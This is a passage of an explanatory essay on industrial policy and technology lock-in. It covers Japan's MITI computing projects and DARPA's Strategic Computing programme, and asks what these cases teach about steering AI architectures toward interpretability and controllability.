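# Can states choose which path a technology takes? The record of industrial policy and its lessons for steering AI architectures

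## What does it mean for a state to steer a technology?

Industrial policy is deliberate government action to change what an economy makes or which technologies it develops. The World Bank (2026) similarly describes it as the tools governments use to shape production instead of leaving it to markets alone. Examples include subsidies for chip factories, tariffs that shelter young carmakers, and state laboratories that work on new kinds of engines. *Industrial Policy Is Adapting to Crises, but Remains Hard to Implement Effectively* (Jakubik, Jaumotte and colleagues, International Monetary Fund, 2026) counts more than 52,000 industrial policy measures in 75 countries since 2009. The number introduced in 2025 was 2.5 times the average before the pandemic.

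The economic case for intervening is that private and public gains can differ. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), in their research review *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, describe several ways this happens. Firms underinvest in knowledge that rivals can copy. Two industries that need each other may both fail to start because neither will move first. Some producers need a particular port or training course that only the state is likely to supply. They regard the usual objections as practical ones, that officials may not know where these gaps lie and that companies may obtain public money by lobbying. Central to their definition of industrial policy is the government's choice to promote X and not Y, although the "not Y" usually goes unstated.

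### Sectors and paths

A government can steer technology at two levels. It can back a whole sector, such as computers or ships, or it can favour one technical path within the sector, meaning one of several rival ways of building a technology. AI has had at least two such paths. In logic programming, people write down facts and rules, and the machine derives conclusions from them. A neural network is a set of simple numerical units, and a computer adjusts the connections between them by training on examples. A path that dominates its field, as neural networks now dominate AI, is called a paradigm.

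A government steers a technology when it acts to change which path a field takes, rather than how much is invested in the field overall. Japan's Fifth Generation project did this in the 1980s by funding machines built for logic programming, whereas doubling the budget for all AI research would not be steering. Steering also requires officials to make harder judgments. A government that backs computers in general has to be right that computers will matter, but one that backs a particular kind of computer also has to be right about an engineering question on which specialists may disagree.

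The tools of steering, or levers, act at different points in a technology's life:

- Research funding comes earliest. In a specified call the funder names the technology it wants, and in an open call applicants propose it.
- Prizes pay for a result and usually leave the method open, so they steer only if the result suits one path better than another.
- Public purchasing gives a path its first customers.
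- Standards fix properties that products must share, and can shut out a design without banning it.
- Taxes and subsidies change what one path costs relative to another.
- Binding rules permit some designs and forbid others. A technology-forcing rule goes further and sets a requirement that existing products cannot yet meet, so that industry has to develop ones that can.

The World Bank's 2026 briefing *Industrial Policy for Development* calls a policy "first-choice" if it subsidises the activity that the market undersupplies, and "second-choice" if it works through a neighbouring market. If firms do too little research on a safer design, a grant for that research addresses the shortfall directly. A tariff on the competing product addresses it indirectly and may have other effects.

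In AI, the path at issue is often a system's architecture, the basic design that determines what parts it has and how information passes between them. Proposals to steer AI tend to ask for either interpretability or controllability. AI is interpretable if people can read its internal workings or reasoning well enough to explain and predict what it does, and controllable if people can reliably limit, correct and stop it. A system can have one property without the other. For example, engineers may be able to shut down a model reliably without being able to explain its behaviour. They may also understand a model thoroughly but be unable to correct it if copies run on computers that nobody supervises. Both properties come in degrees, so a government that wanted to favour either would have to specify how much is enough and how to measure it.

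### Three tests for a case of steering

Any claim that a state steered a technology raises three separate questions: whether the field took the path the state wanted, whether the state caused it to, and whether the path was a good one. A yes to one doesn't guarantee a yes to the others, since a field may take the government's preferred path for its own reasons, and a government may succeed in pushing a field into a bad design.

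Each question needs a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. *Lessons from Past Industrial Policies* (Alvarez, Gallezot et al., 2025), a French Treasury study of eight countries between 1945 and 2000, describes a useful example, France's Calcul Plan. In 1966 the French government set out to create a national computer industry that could compete with IBM, the American market leader. It supported a new firm, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII), with research subsidies and with incentives for public bodies to buy French. CII built general-purpose computers whose operating systems were incompatible with IBM's. It lost money, and the government abandoned the plan in 1975. The plan had backed both a sector, French computers, and a path within that sector, computers that could not work with IBM's.

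The number of CII machines in use is a poor measure of whether French computing took the path the state chose, because the state had encouraged its own offices to buy them. Private companies were freer to choose, so their purchases are a better guide to what buyers would have done without that pressure, and CII failed to win them over.

It is harder to say whether the state caused the outcome. IBM was already ahead in 1966, and perhaps no French policy would have closed the gap. Even if CII had thrived, some French firm might have succeeded without state help.

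Alvarez and colleagues attribute the failure partly to unsuitable technological positioning. This judgement about whether the path was good compares CII's computers with ones it did not build, presumably machines that could run alongside IBM's. Nobody can observe how those would have sold.

Juhász and colleagues also distinguish effectiveness from efficiency. A policy that raises investment in steel as intended is effective, but it is inefficient if the market failure is in pharmaceuticals. They add that a single failure is weak evidence against a policy, because a government that backs uncertain ventures should expect some to fail. The US Department of Energy guaranteed loans to Solyndra, a solar cell maker that collapsed, and to Tesla, which the guarantee helped to survive. They argue that a government needs the ability to let losers go more than the ability to pick winners. Letting losers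 go is harder when a government has staked a whole field on one path than when it has backed several.

### What the causal studies cover

Older research on industrial policy mostly lacked the comparison. Economists lined up industries by how much support each received, saw that the heavily supported ones tended to perform worse, and inferred that support did not work. Juhász and colleagues use a small model to show why the inference fails. They write an industry's performance, g, as

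g = (1 − θ(1 − s))A − φα(s)

Here A is how well the industry would do with no market failure, θ is the size of the failure on a scale from 0 to 1, and s is the subsidy on the same scale. The last term, φα(s), is the cost of running the subsidy, which rises ever faster as s grows.

In an invented example, A is 10 and the subsidy costs 5s². A government that cares only about performance will set s equal to θ. An industry with a small failure of 0.2 gets a subsidy of 0.2 and scores 8.2, where it would have scored 8 without help. An industry with a failure of 0.6 gets a subsidy of 0.6 and scores 5.8, where it would have scored 4. The policy helped both industries, and helped the weaker one more. But someone comparing the two would see only that the industry with the larger subsidy performed worse. A corrupt government that pays its friends produces the same pattern, so we cannot use the correlation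 to tell a good government from a bad one.

Newer studies look for cases where something other than an industry's own prospects decided who got support or protection. In a 2018 paper, Juhász used the Napoleonic blockade of 1806 to 1813, which happened to protect some French regions from British cotton yarn more than others. The better-protected regions built more mechanised spinning capacity, and the industry stayed there after the blockade ended. Lane found that South Korea's drive under President Park Chung-hee to build heavy and chemical industries raised output and productivity in those industries. Other work found that American research during the Second World War shaped where innovation happened for decades.

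Juhász, Lane and Rodrik conclude from this literature that industrial policy has typically moved resources in the intended direction, often with large and lasting effects. They view it more favourably than the previous generation of economists did, and two of the three sectoral studies they rely on most are their own, one by Juhász and one by Lane. They acknowledge that when chance decides who gets support, a good result shows that support can work, but not that it will work when politicians and lobbyists decide.

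Jakubik and colleagues are less optimistic about industrial policy. They find that support tends to make targeted sectors more competitive only briefly, and mostly when they were already competitive. Economy-wide reforms of institutions and regulation can raise output in inefficient industries by as much as 10 per cent over the medium term, five times the gain that follows industrial policies.

Very little of this evidence concerns the choice of path. The studies compare industries, regions and firms that received more or less support, and hardly ever compare one design with its rival. A few come close. In the wartime programme and the Apollo programme of the 1960s, American officials did pick technologies, among them radar, mass-produced penicillin and the guidance computer for the lunar lander. The wartime research also seems to have shifted the long-run direction of American invention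 towards electronics and communications. But those studies mainly measure what happened to the places that got the money, not whether a different guidance computer would have served better. In another study that Juhász and colleagues review, Hanlon found that North American shipyards with more protection from British competition moved from wooden to metal ships. That was a choice between an old technique and a new one, which is easier than choosing between two new techniques of unknown merit. In the evidence that Jakubik and colleagues gathered, support for the green transition, which favours clean technologies over dirty ones, did better than most other support and brought more durable gains, though the gains they measured were in competitiveness.

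The evidence is also thin for some of the levers. The OECD's *Are industrial policy instruments effective?*, a review covering mostly rich countries, rates the evidence on targeted instruments and on demand-side instruments, such as public purchasing, as limited and inconclusive. Most of the evidence on technology paths therefore comes from case histories. Drawing on such histories, the Direction générale du Trésor, the French Treasury department that published the study of the Calcul Plan, lists competition between technology options among the factors for success.

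### Lock-in and the price of starting late

Steering would have little point if the better technology always won in the end. The standard argument that it may not win comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur and depends on increasing returns, which means that a technology becomes more attractive as more people use it or invest in it. Arthur's *Increasing Returns* gives hydroelectric power as a counterexample, since it becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out. Railway gauges do have increasing returns. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* points out that a railway gains more from a given gauge when more of the lines it connects with use that gauge. Experience can also produce increasing returns, because engineers improve the designs that people use.

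Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, imagined people choosing between two new technologies, A and B. They arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses once. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each adopter compares the payoffs from the two technologies. The payoff from a technology is its personal value to the adopter plus an added benefit for each person already using it.

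Suppose some adopters value technology B at 10 and technology A at 8, and gain 0.1 for each person already using the technology they choose. If A and B have equal numbers of users, these adopters choose B. Each user in A's lead offsets 0.1 of B's advantage of 2, so once A leads by more than 20 users, they choose A even though they prefer B. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online exposition, gives the general rule that such adopters switch to A when its lead exceeds the difference in personal value divided by the gain per user.

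Until then the lead rises and falls at random, like a running tally of coin tosses. Eventually it crosses the threshold on one side or the other, and then every newcomer makes the same choice and the lead only grows. This is lock-in, a state in which a field stays on one path because of past investment, even if another might have been better. The better technology won't necessarily win, because the outcome can depend on who happened to arrive first.

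Suppose a government tries to help B when A already leads by 50. An adopter who prefers B gets 5 more from A's larger following but 2 less from A itself, so the government must pay that person a subsidy of 3 to choose B. At a lead of 100, the subsidy rises to 8. Paying only these adopters leaves A's lead roughly where it was, because the half of newcomers who prefer A still choose A. To reverse the lock-in, the government has to pay them too. If they mirror the first group, valuing A at 10 and B at 8, and the government pays every newcomer just enough to choose B until B has locked in, the average bill is as follows.

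| A's lead when the government starts | Subsidy to keep one person who prefers B on B | Average total cost of locking the field into B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 41 |
| 50 | 3 | 147.5 |
| 100 | 8 | 525 |

The figures are only as reliable as the assumptions, but under increasing returns, steering costs more the later it starts. Arthur concluded in an earlier version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), that a government with a clear favourite should tilt the process towards it at the outset. He warned that later help is hard to judge, because a small subsidy to the excluded technology achieves nothing and a large one can drive out the technology that was winning.

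This advice is hard to follow because a government knows least at the outset about which path deserves its help. Arthur conceded that a technology's eventual returns may be hard to determine, and that exploring many unknown paths has costs. He also showed that lock-in does not always occur. If the benefits of having more users level off, two technologies may keep sharing the market, and timing then matters much less.

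### Is harmful lock-in common?

In their 1995 paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis accepted that history shapes technology but denied that it often causes harm that a government could have prevented. They used the contest between two home video formats, VHS and Beta, to separate claims that other writers had run together. If the two were equally good and VHS won by luck, history affected the outcome but left nobody worse off. If Beta later turned out to be better but no one could have known it at the time, people may regret the choice, but they made no avoidable mistake. The market failed only if someone could have known that Beta was better and there was a workable way of switching to it. Liebowitz and Margolis call this last case third-degree path dependence and argue that it needs very restrictive conditions.

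They consider a case where A is better at the start but B will be much better once it has many users. They argue that adopters who know this and expect many users will choose B from the beginning. If only one firm knows it, that firm can acquire the rights to B, pay early users to join, and recover the money from later ones. They calculate that in Arthur's numerical example with 100 eventual users, an owner of A could profitably spend up to 1,450 on such inducements and an owner of B up to 2,090, so the owner of B can outbid the owner of A. If nobody knows that B will be better, a government wouldn't know to choose it either.

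The history of video recorders supports Liebowitz and Margolis. Sony put Betamax on sale in 1975, and VHS machines reached American shops only in 1977. VHS used a larger cassette that held more tape, so it could record for longer, which buyers wanted. It overcame Betamax's two-year head start and was outselling it in the United States within months. Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the most famous example of harmful lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard, which Arthur had called manifestly inefficient.

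The two sides disagree partly because they have different technologies in mind. Arthur assumed that A and B were open to everyone, with no owner to bid for early users, but the remedy Liebowitz and Margolis describe needs an owner. That remedy also works only for benefits that users will pay for. If a design mainly protects bystanders, for example by making accidents rarer, its owner cannot charge the people it protects and may be outbid by the owner of a more dangerous design.

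Their argument still sets a demanding standard for steering. A government that says it is rescuing a field from a bad path should be able to show that people could recognise the better path at the time, and explain why no private party stood to profit from backing it. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) later wrote that claims of inferior lock-in had no empirical support in private markets, but that less is known outside them. Many of the choices that matter for steering are made outside private markets, in research funding, military purchasing and fields such as nuclear power, where governments strongly influenced which reactors were built.

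## Did Japan's MITI pick the right paths in computing?

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) chose between technical paths in computing from the 1960s onwards, largely by paying rival companies to do research together. Many Western observers gave it much of the credit for the rise of Japan's computer industry. The first of its two best-known computing projects, in the late 1970s, helped Japanese firms catch up with American chipmakers. The second tried to build a new kind of computer for AI in the 1980s and found almost no customers.

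### Catching up with IBM

For its first twenty years in computing, MITI mainly tried to catch up with IBM. Ray (1993), in *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology*, describes how the ministry restricted imports, pressed IBM to open its patents to Japanese firms, and supported a company that bought Japanese computers and rented them out cheaply. The ministry's first joint research project in computing, from 1962 to 1966, did poorly. Three firms each built parts of a computer meant to rival an IBM model, but the parts were hard to combine, and IBM released a better range in the meantime.

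In 1972 MITI started the New Series project, Japan's first to develop computers compatible with IBM's. France's Plan Calcul had backed incompatible machines and failed to win private customers. The Japanese firms eventually matched the performance of IBM's machines at prices 15 to 20 per cent lower. MITI had less power over these firms than its reputation suggests. It wanted the six main computer makers to form two or three groups, but they refused to merge and agreed only to work in pairs.

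The VLSI project of 1976 to 1980 came next. VLSI (very large-scale integration) means packing a great many transistors onto one chip. American firms were ahead, and IBM was rumoured to be planning a new line of computers that would use such chips. Ray puts the project's cost at ¥72 billion, of which the government paid ¥30 billion, or 42 per cent. Sakakibara (1999), in *Knowledge Sharing in Cooperative Research and Development*, gives ¥130 billion for 1975 to 1985, with a public share of 22 per cent, or about ¥29 billion. The two roughly agree on the public money but differ over how much private spending to count as part of the project.

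Five competing firms took part: Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, NEC and Toshiba. Engineers from all five did a small part of the work in a shared laboratory, on basic techniques that everyone needed. Most of the work took place in two other laboratories, one belonging to Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi and the other to NEC and Toshiba, and was closer to what each firm meant to sell. The project produced more than 1,000 patents, fewer than 20 per cent of them owned by more than one company. The firms had been reluctant to join. According to Ray, they joined because the subsidy let participants double or even treble their research spending in the area, and a firm that stayed out would have fallen behind.

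By 1980 Japanese firms led the world in VLSI chips, but it is less clear that MITI was the reason. The political scientist Daniel Okimoto, whom Ray quotes, wrote that "Japanese companies probably would have made such advances anyway" and that the project mainly brought them forward. MITI also didn't have to pick a path, because American firms had already shown that smaller and denser circuits were the way forward, and customers were waiting for the chips. Ray argues that MITI did well when foreign leaders had marked out the direction, and badly in fields such as software and AI, where nobody had. MITI's SIGMA software project, for instance, spent ¥25 billion from 1985 on programming tools that were no better than those already on sale, and it sold very few.

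### The bet on logic programming

MITI launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. Engineers had distinguished earlier generations of computers by their components, from vacuum tubes to VLSI chips, but the fifth was to be distinguished by its ability to understand speech, reason, and explain how it had reached its conclusions. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, gives the cost as ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million. The government paid all of it, although MITI had expected the eight participating companies to match its funding. The companies only lent researchers to the project's central laboratory, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), and the government paid for those researchers too.

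ICOT proposed that logical inference would be the core operation of future computers, and chose logic programming as the way to write their software. Suppose a logic program contains three facts: Ann is a parent of Bob, Ann is a parent of Carol, and Carol is a parent of Dan. It also contains a rule: X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. A user asks for Ann's grandchildren. Nobody has written a procedure for finding grandchildren, but the computer can work out the answer:

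1. It matches the question to the rule, which turns it into two smaller questions: who are Ann's children, and who are their children?
2. It takes the first child in the list, Bob, and looks for his children. There are none.
3. It goes back to the last point where it had a choice, discards Bob, and tries Carol.
4. It finds Dan.

The return in step 3 is called backtracking. Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, backtracks automatically, and *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (Körner, Leuschel and colleagues, 2022) includes this kind of automatic search in its definition of the language.

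The planners had reason to think that such programs would suit parallel hardware, meaning computers with many processors working at once. Changing the order of instructions in a conventional program usually changes the result, but facts and rules are true in any order, so one processor could look for Bob's children while another looked for Carol's. Advances in chips had made machines with many processors feasible, and the planners believed that AI would need the extra power. Logic programming was supposed to connect AI to parallel hardware, since it could express the reasoning and also divide it among the processors. *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency* (Ueda 2018), an account by the designer of the project's main language, calls this idea the "central working hypothesis".

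Logic programming and parallel hardware were harder to combine than this suggests. Suppose one processor provisionally picks Bob and passes his name to a hundred others, which start work on it. If the first processor then backtracks, the others have to undo everything they did with Bob's name, including any messages they sent on. Körner and colleagues recount that Ehud Shapiro, a computer scientist visiting ICOT, designed a language that avoided this problem by replacing backtracking with committed choice. Each rule begins with a test, called a guard. The computer runs the first rule whose guard succeeds and permanently drops the alternatives, so no processor has to undo its work.

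The disadvantage is that the computer no longer searches by itself. If the family program commits to Bob, it will never find Dan unless the programmer writes extra code to list all of Ann's children and check each one. ICOT accepted this, and within a few years the project had given up the automatic search that had made logic programming attractive for reasoning. Ueda's language Guarded Horn Clauses, which led to the project's core language, KL1, used the same approach. Ueda wrote in *Designing a Concurrent Programming Language* (1990) that Guarded Horn Clauses began as a study of parallel logic programming but turned out to be a language for concurrent programming, which means coordinating many processes at once. Körner and colleagues think that the move away from Prolog lost much of what was elegant and useful about it, and arguably reduced the project's impact.

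ICOT and the companies did build the machines, starting with the Personal Sequential Inference machines (PSI), single-user computers designed to run logic programs one step at a time. The Parallel Inference Machines (PIM) followed. MITI had promised a machine with 1,000 processors by 1992. When ICOT presented its results that June, the three largest machines had 256 processors each, and MITI extended the project to finish the work.

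### Why the machines did not sell

The PIM machines were fast. *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project*, a survey and evaluation by Feigenbaum and Shrobe (1993), put their speed at 150 million logical inferences per second, within the range ICOT had planned.

But ordinary computers had also improved. In his *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* (1992), the British computer scientist Keith Clark wrote that the PSI machines surely had no market, because the latest Prolog compilers gave comparable performance on $5,000 workstations. (A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular processor.) The workstations also ran all the other software people depended on. Computers built for Lisp, the main language of American AI research, had already lost their market in the same way.

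Special-purpose computers risk being overtaken during development whenever general-purpose ones are improving quickly. If ordinary workstations double in speed every two years, a special-purpose machine that takes six years to develop must be eight times as fast as the workstations on sale at the start just to match those on sale when it is finished. General-purpose processors also benefited from increasing returns, because their makers could spread the cost of each new design over far more buyers.

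Better hardware would not have solved everything. Feigenbaum and Shrobe report that ICOT's applications never got beyond demonstrations, and that the computer makers became disenchanted because the project lacked useful applications and used a programming language outside the mainstream. At the 1992 exhibition, NEC left its logo off its own equipment. Ray notes that companies have a reason to keep a project close to what they can sell when they contribute their own money to it. The companies had helped fund the VLSI project but not this one.

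Ray cites a March 1992 article in *Nature*, which argued that by the mid-1980s neural networks and the highly parallel computers of an American company, Thinking Machines, already looked more promising than the project's approach. But by then MITI had told the Ministry of Finance that it would build a 1,000-processor logic machine, and it felt bound to carry on.

Liebowitz and Margolis would ask whether anyone could have recognised the better path at the time. The case that someone could have is stronger for general-purpose computers. Companies could see workstations getting faster and cheaper throughout the 1980s, and MITI could have moved the software onto them much sooner than it did. ICOT's researchers eventually spent part of the extension rewriting their programs for conventional machines. The answer is much less clear for neural networks, which did not come to dominate AI until the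 2010s. A switch to them in 1986 would have come about 25 years before that.

### The evaluations of 1992

As the ten-year project ended, foreign researchers wrote evaluations of it. Tick (1992) remarks in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that most of them praised the vision and named the lack of commercially competitive hardware as the main failure. The researchers disagreed about the choice of path.

The most enthusiastic evaluator was the German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), he called the exclusive commitment to logic "a real bargain in all respects". He pointed to programs whose speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processors, and to the amount of parallel software that ICOT had written in about two and a half years. He took this as proof that logic makes software production more efficient by orders of magnitude, although nobody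 had written the same software by other methods for comparison. He left open whether general-purpose parallel machines would have served as well as the specialized ones, or better.

Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, defended the choice of logic by arguing that there was no alternative in 1982, because neural networks were "a good seven years away". He considered the planning the most valuable part of the project, since Japan brought its experts together, gathered information from around the world, and spread the resulting plan through its industry. Clark believed the claims that ICOT, the project's research institute, made about its programming language KL1. But he told ICOT that outsiders would not, because it had yet to write documentation good enough for programmers elsewhere to repeat the experiments.

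Much of the disagreement is about whether a state should stick to a technical goal once it has chosen it. Bibel admired the Japanese for keeping their long-range goals unchanged for so long. Ray reports that critics saw this persistence as the main fault, since ICOT could not take up promising ideas outside the original plan. Bibel's view makes sense if the main danger is giving up on a good path too early. But the project had few ways of finding out that its path was bad, because it had no customers and its sponsors had no money of their own at stake.

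The evaluators were well qualified to judge the research, but they also had reasons to like the path. Clark had helped create logic programming, and Tick had spent a year at ICOT on a visitors' grant.

Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) argue in *Japan's technology policy* that commercial success is the wrong measure of the project, because it never aimed to make Japanese industry more competitive. They write that its main purpose was publicly funded basic research for the benefit of the international community, and that it achieved this. There is some truth in this, since ICOT made its software freely available and 184 researchers, all under 35, worked in its laboratory in the first ten years. The defence fits the early plans less well. The planners had spoken of machines for the 1990s that would raise the productivity of office workers, and MITI had asked companies to pay half. Even if the purpose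 was basic research, judging the project would still require comparing its results with what ¥54 billion could have bought if Japanese computer scientists had chosen their own topics.

### The response abroad

The project had a larger effect on other governments than on the computer market. Ray cites a count of some 20 national programmes that followed its announcement. Britain's Alvey Programme, one of the first, ran from 1983 to 1988 and spent £350 million, £200 million of it from the government, on about 200 joint projects between companies and universities. Its official evaluators, including Ray, found that it had strengthened British research and its links with industry, but that British information technology firms had lost market share while it ran.

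The European Community's ESPRIT programme was another response, and American officials used the Japanese challenge to argue for the Strategic Computing programme. The United States also relaxed its antitrust law in 1984 so that competitors could do research together. Körner and colleagues connect the project with the founding of two joint industrial laboratories, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation in the United States and the European Computer Research Centre. Both worked on computers for Prolog. ICOT had given up on running full Prolog in parallel, and much of the work on that problem took place outside Japan.

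These programmes mostly copied how Japan organised research, and only a few also adopted logic programming. According to Sakakibara, governments wanted to repeat the apparent success of the VLSI project. Ray thinks the governments misunderstood it. The VLSI project had worked on products close to sale, and the companies had shared little of what they knew. Alvey and its successors funded research far from the market, which firms were expected to share. The model these programmes had copied was closer to the Fifth Generation project, which had no results yet.

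### Neural networks in the Real World Computing programme

MITI's next ten-year project, the Real World Computing programme, began in 1992 and did include neural networks. Treleaven wrote that replacing "logic" with "neural networks" in the previous project's plan would make the two plans almost identical. The comparison is a little unfair, because the new programme spread its money more widely. Ray describes it as an attempt to avoid the earlier mistake by pursuing several approaches and choosing among them halfway through.

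United Nations University's *Computational bases* describes the plan, which covered parallel computers with up to a million processors, optical computing, and neural networks. At the time, researchers usually simulated neural networks on conventional computers, which was very slow. The programme would build special hardware, first for a network of 10,000 artificial neurons and later for one of about a million. The planners admitted that nobody yet knew which kind of neural network was best.

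MITI's planners were right about neural networks, and roughly right about the scale. In 2012 a University of Toronto team won an image-recognition contest with a network of more than half a million artificial neurons, which did much to persuade the field to adopt neural networks. But the team did not need special neural hardware, because it could train the network on two graphics cards made for video games. Neither those cards nor the collection of more than a million labelled photographs used for training existed in 1992.

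MITI backed neural networks twenty years before they succeeded, but Japan did not lead the field when they did. Arthur's advice to help a technology at the outset depends on early users attracting later ones. In 1992, neural networks could not attract many users even with a subsidy, because computers were too slow and there was too little training data. MITI also can't claim to have steered the field towards neural networks, since its planners included them partly because researchers elsewhere were already interested in them.

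### Evidence from many industries and projects

These cases are famous because they were unusual, and economists have tried to judge Japanese policy from larger samples. *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955-1990)* (Beason and Weinstein, 1993; final version 1996) compared whole sectors of the economy. It measured how much more support each sector received than the average, through low-interest government loans, tax relief, subsidies and protection from imports, and tested whether the favoured sectors became more productive one year and five years later. The study found that a disproportionate share of the support went to slow-growing sectors, and it found no evidence that the support raised productivity. The policy did draw capital and workers into the favoured sectors, but this was apparently not an efficient use of them.

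Pinkovskiy (2008), in *Growth, Productivity, and Policy Instruments During the Lost Decade*, repeated the analysis for the 1990s and found no robust link between state support and growth. Electrical machinery, which includes much of the electronics industry, grew fastest, at 6.4 per cent a year, but received a slightly below-average share of loans from the state's development bank. Mining had by far the largest tax breaks but shrank by 3.1 per cent a year. Pinkovskiy concludes that political influence explains the pattern of support better than any plan for growth.

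This evidence counts against the idea that Japanese officials generally picked winners. It is weaker evidence that their support did no good. As Juhász and colleagues point out, a government that helps the industries with the biggest problems will also appear to back losers. Looking at growth in later years reduces this difficulty but doesn't remove it, because officials may support an industry when they expect it to decline.

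*When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 2002) came closer to the question of steering. It studied joint research projects that the Japanese government sponsored between 1980 and 1992, with usable data on about 145. The Japanese Patent Office helped identify the types of patent that matched each project's goals. The study then compared how many such patents the participating firms took out before, during and after the project with how many similar firms outside the project took out.

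Participants and non-participants both patented more in the chosen fields once a project had started. Either the government had picked fields that were already growing, or knowledge spread from the participants to everyone else. Participants still gained more, by about 5 per cent in the strictest comparison, which allows for lasting differences between firms and between projects. That figure counts patents that the firms also obtained in the United States. Firms seldom seek American patents for minor ideas, so the count partly measures quality. The true effect may differ, because inventions from many of the projects belonged to the joint body, and firms seem to have delayed some patents until the project was over.

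The government therefore moved companies a little further along the path it had named. The path may still not have been worth following, since companies can patent inventions on a path that the market later abandons. This may be why Branstetter and Sakakibara find better results from more basic research, although the Fifth Generation project was basic research and sold almost nothing. On their five-point scale, a project half a point more basic than another had about 30 per cent more growth in patenting. Projects also did better when their members worked on similar technologies and could learn from one another. The size of the budget made little measurable difference. The average project in their data cost about ¥9.6 billion, less than a fifth of what MITI spent on the Fifth Generation.

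## How did DARPA change the path of computing and AI?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds research for the US Department of Defense, which set it up in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched the first Sputnik satellites. The agency later funded the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In 1983 it began Strategic Computing in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. Both projects relied on AI whose knowledge people wrote down by hand, and both missed their main goals, but DARPA was quicker than MITI to drop the parts that were failing. DARPA probably influenced the path of AI more through a smaller effort that tested rival speech recognition systems on the same recordings.

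### How the agency works

DARPA employs programme managers but has no laboratories. Most of the managers come from universities, companies or the armed forces and stay for three to five years. Each looks for a technical opportunity, builds a programme around it, chooses the teams and visits them regularly. *ARPA and SCI*, an essay on the agency's computing research, repeats a joke describing them as "75 entrepreneurs held together by a common travel agent". Most science funders instead ask panels of researchers to rate proposals, and then largely leave the winners alone.

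A DARPA manager usually pays several teams to work on the same problem. In the late 1980s, for example, eight contractors worked on nine speech recognition projects. Often the manager sets the goal and lets applicants propose the method. When DARPA invited ideas for new computer designs in April 1987, it received 38 proposals and funded 15 of them, for $55.7 million.

Managers can also stop a project that disappoints them, and Juhász and colleagues stress the importance of being able to let losers go. Short terms probably make this easier, because a new manager has no reputation at stake in a predecessor's projects. But a new manager may also end work that needed more time.

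### The plan for Strategic Computing

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the fullest history of the programme, puts its cost at just over $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, on top of DARPA's existing computing research. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, pictured the programme as a pyramid. Better chips at the bottom would make parallel computers possible, those computers would run more powerful AI software, and the software would give machines something like human intelligence.

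Kahn thought nobody could schedule such research in detail. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would not pay for it unless it led to something the armed forces could use. They settled on three military applications: an assistant for fighter pilots, a planning system for naval commanders and a vehicle that could drive itself across a battlefield.

All three needed expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules taken from human specialists. For example, a program might flag a possible stuck valve if fuel pressure drops while the pump is running. Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them per second. The plan called for systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 of them per second, at least 120 times as fast. It also called for a general-purpose expert system that engineers could adapt to all three.

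The plan was fragile because each layer depended on the ones below it. If each of four layers had an independent 70 per cent chance of arriving on time, the chance of all four doing so would be only 24 per cent. DARPA also started on the applications before the technology they needed existed, because Congress had paid for the applications.

### What the three applications delivered

The Pilot's Associate combined five expert systems, which planned missions, monitored the aircraft, assessed threats, suggested tactics and communicated with the pilot. DARPA gave $13.2 million to a team led by Lockheed and $8.8 million to another led by McDonnell Aircraft. The companies paid half the cost because they hoped to win a much larger fighter contract.

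In March 1988 Lockheed's version did well in a simulated flight, handling a stuck fuel valve and advising the pilot on evasive action. It needed 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flying, but the engineers had expected this and were counting on faster computers. A harder problem was that the five expert systems sometimes gave conflicting advice, because each had its own objective.

No Pilot's Associate had entered service by the end of the 1990s. A history by the Good Science Project, an organisation concerned with how science is funded, attributes this mainly to tasks nobody yet knew how to program, such as recognising another aircraft's manoeuvres. Roland and Shiman put more weight on politics. Soon after the successful demonstration, DARPA came under pressure to show results and told the Air Force to turn the experiment into a product for existing aircraft, which led the engineers to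 choose cautious designs.

The naval planning system did better. Its developers installed a test version near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor and fed it the same live data headquarters received. Naval officers tried each new version and told the developers what to change. By 1987 the system could cut some planning work from 15 hours to 90 minutes. The Navy had wanted the system from the start and helped pay for it.

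The Army, by contrast, saw no need for the Autonomous Land Vehicle. DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta $10.6 million to build it, with help from the University of Maryland. In May 1985 the vehicle used a video camera to find the edges of a road and followed it for about 1,000 metres in 1,000 seconds. It soon went faster, but changes in light or shadow could make it behave differently from one day to the next. The company spent months preparing for each public demonstration, and one program for avoiding obstacles worked on the demonstration road but not in a parking lot. DARPA cancelled the vehicle in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on its first phase.

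By then DARPA had a second team at work. Ronald Ohlander, the manager responsible for computer vision, had doubted that Martin Marietta would try new ideas while rushing to meet deadlines, so he paid Carnegie Mellon University to build its own test vehicles, called NavLab. The first two cost $1.2 million. The university had no yearly demonstrations to pass, so it could test methods that were promising but slow.

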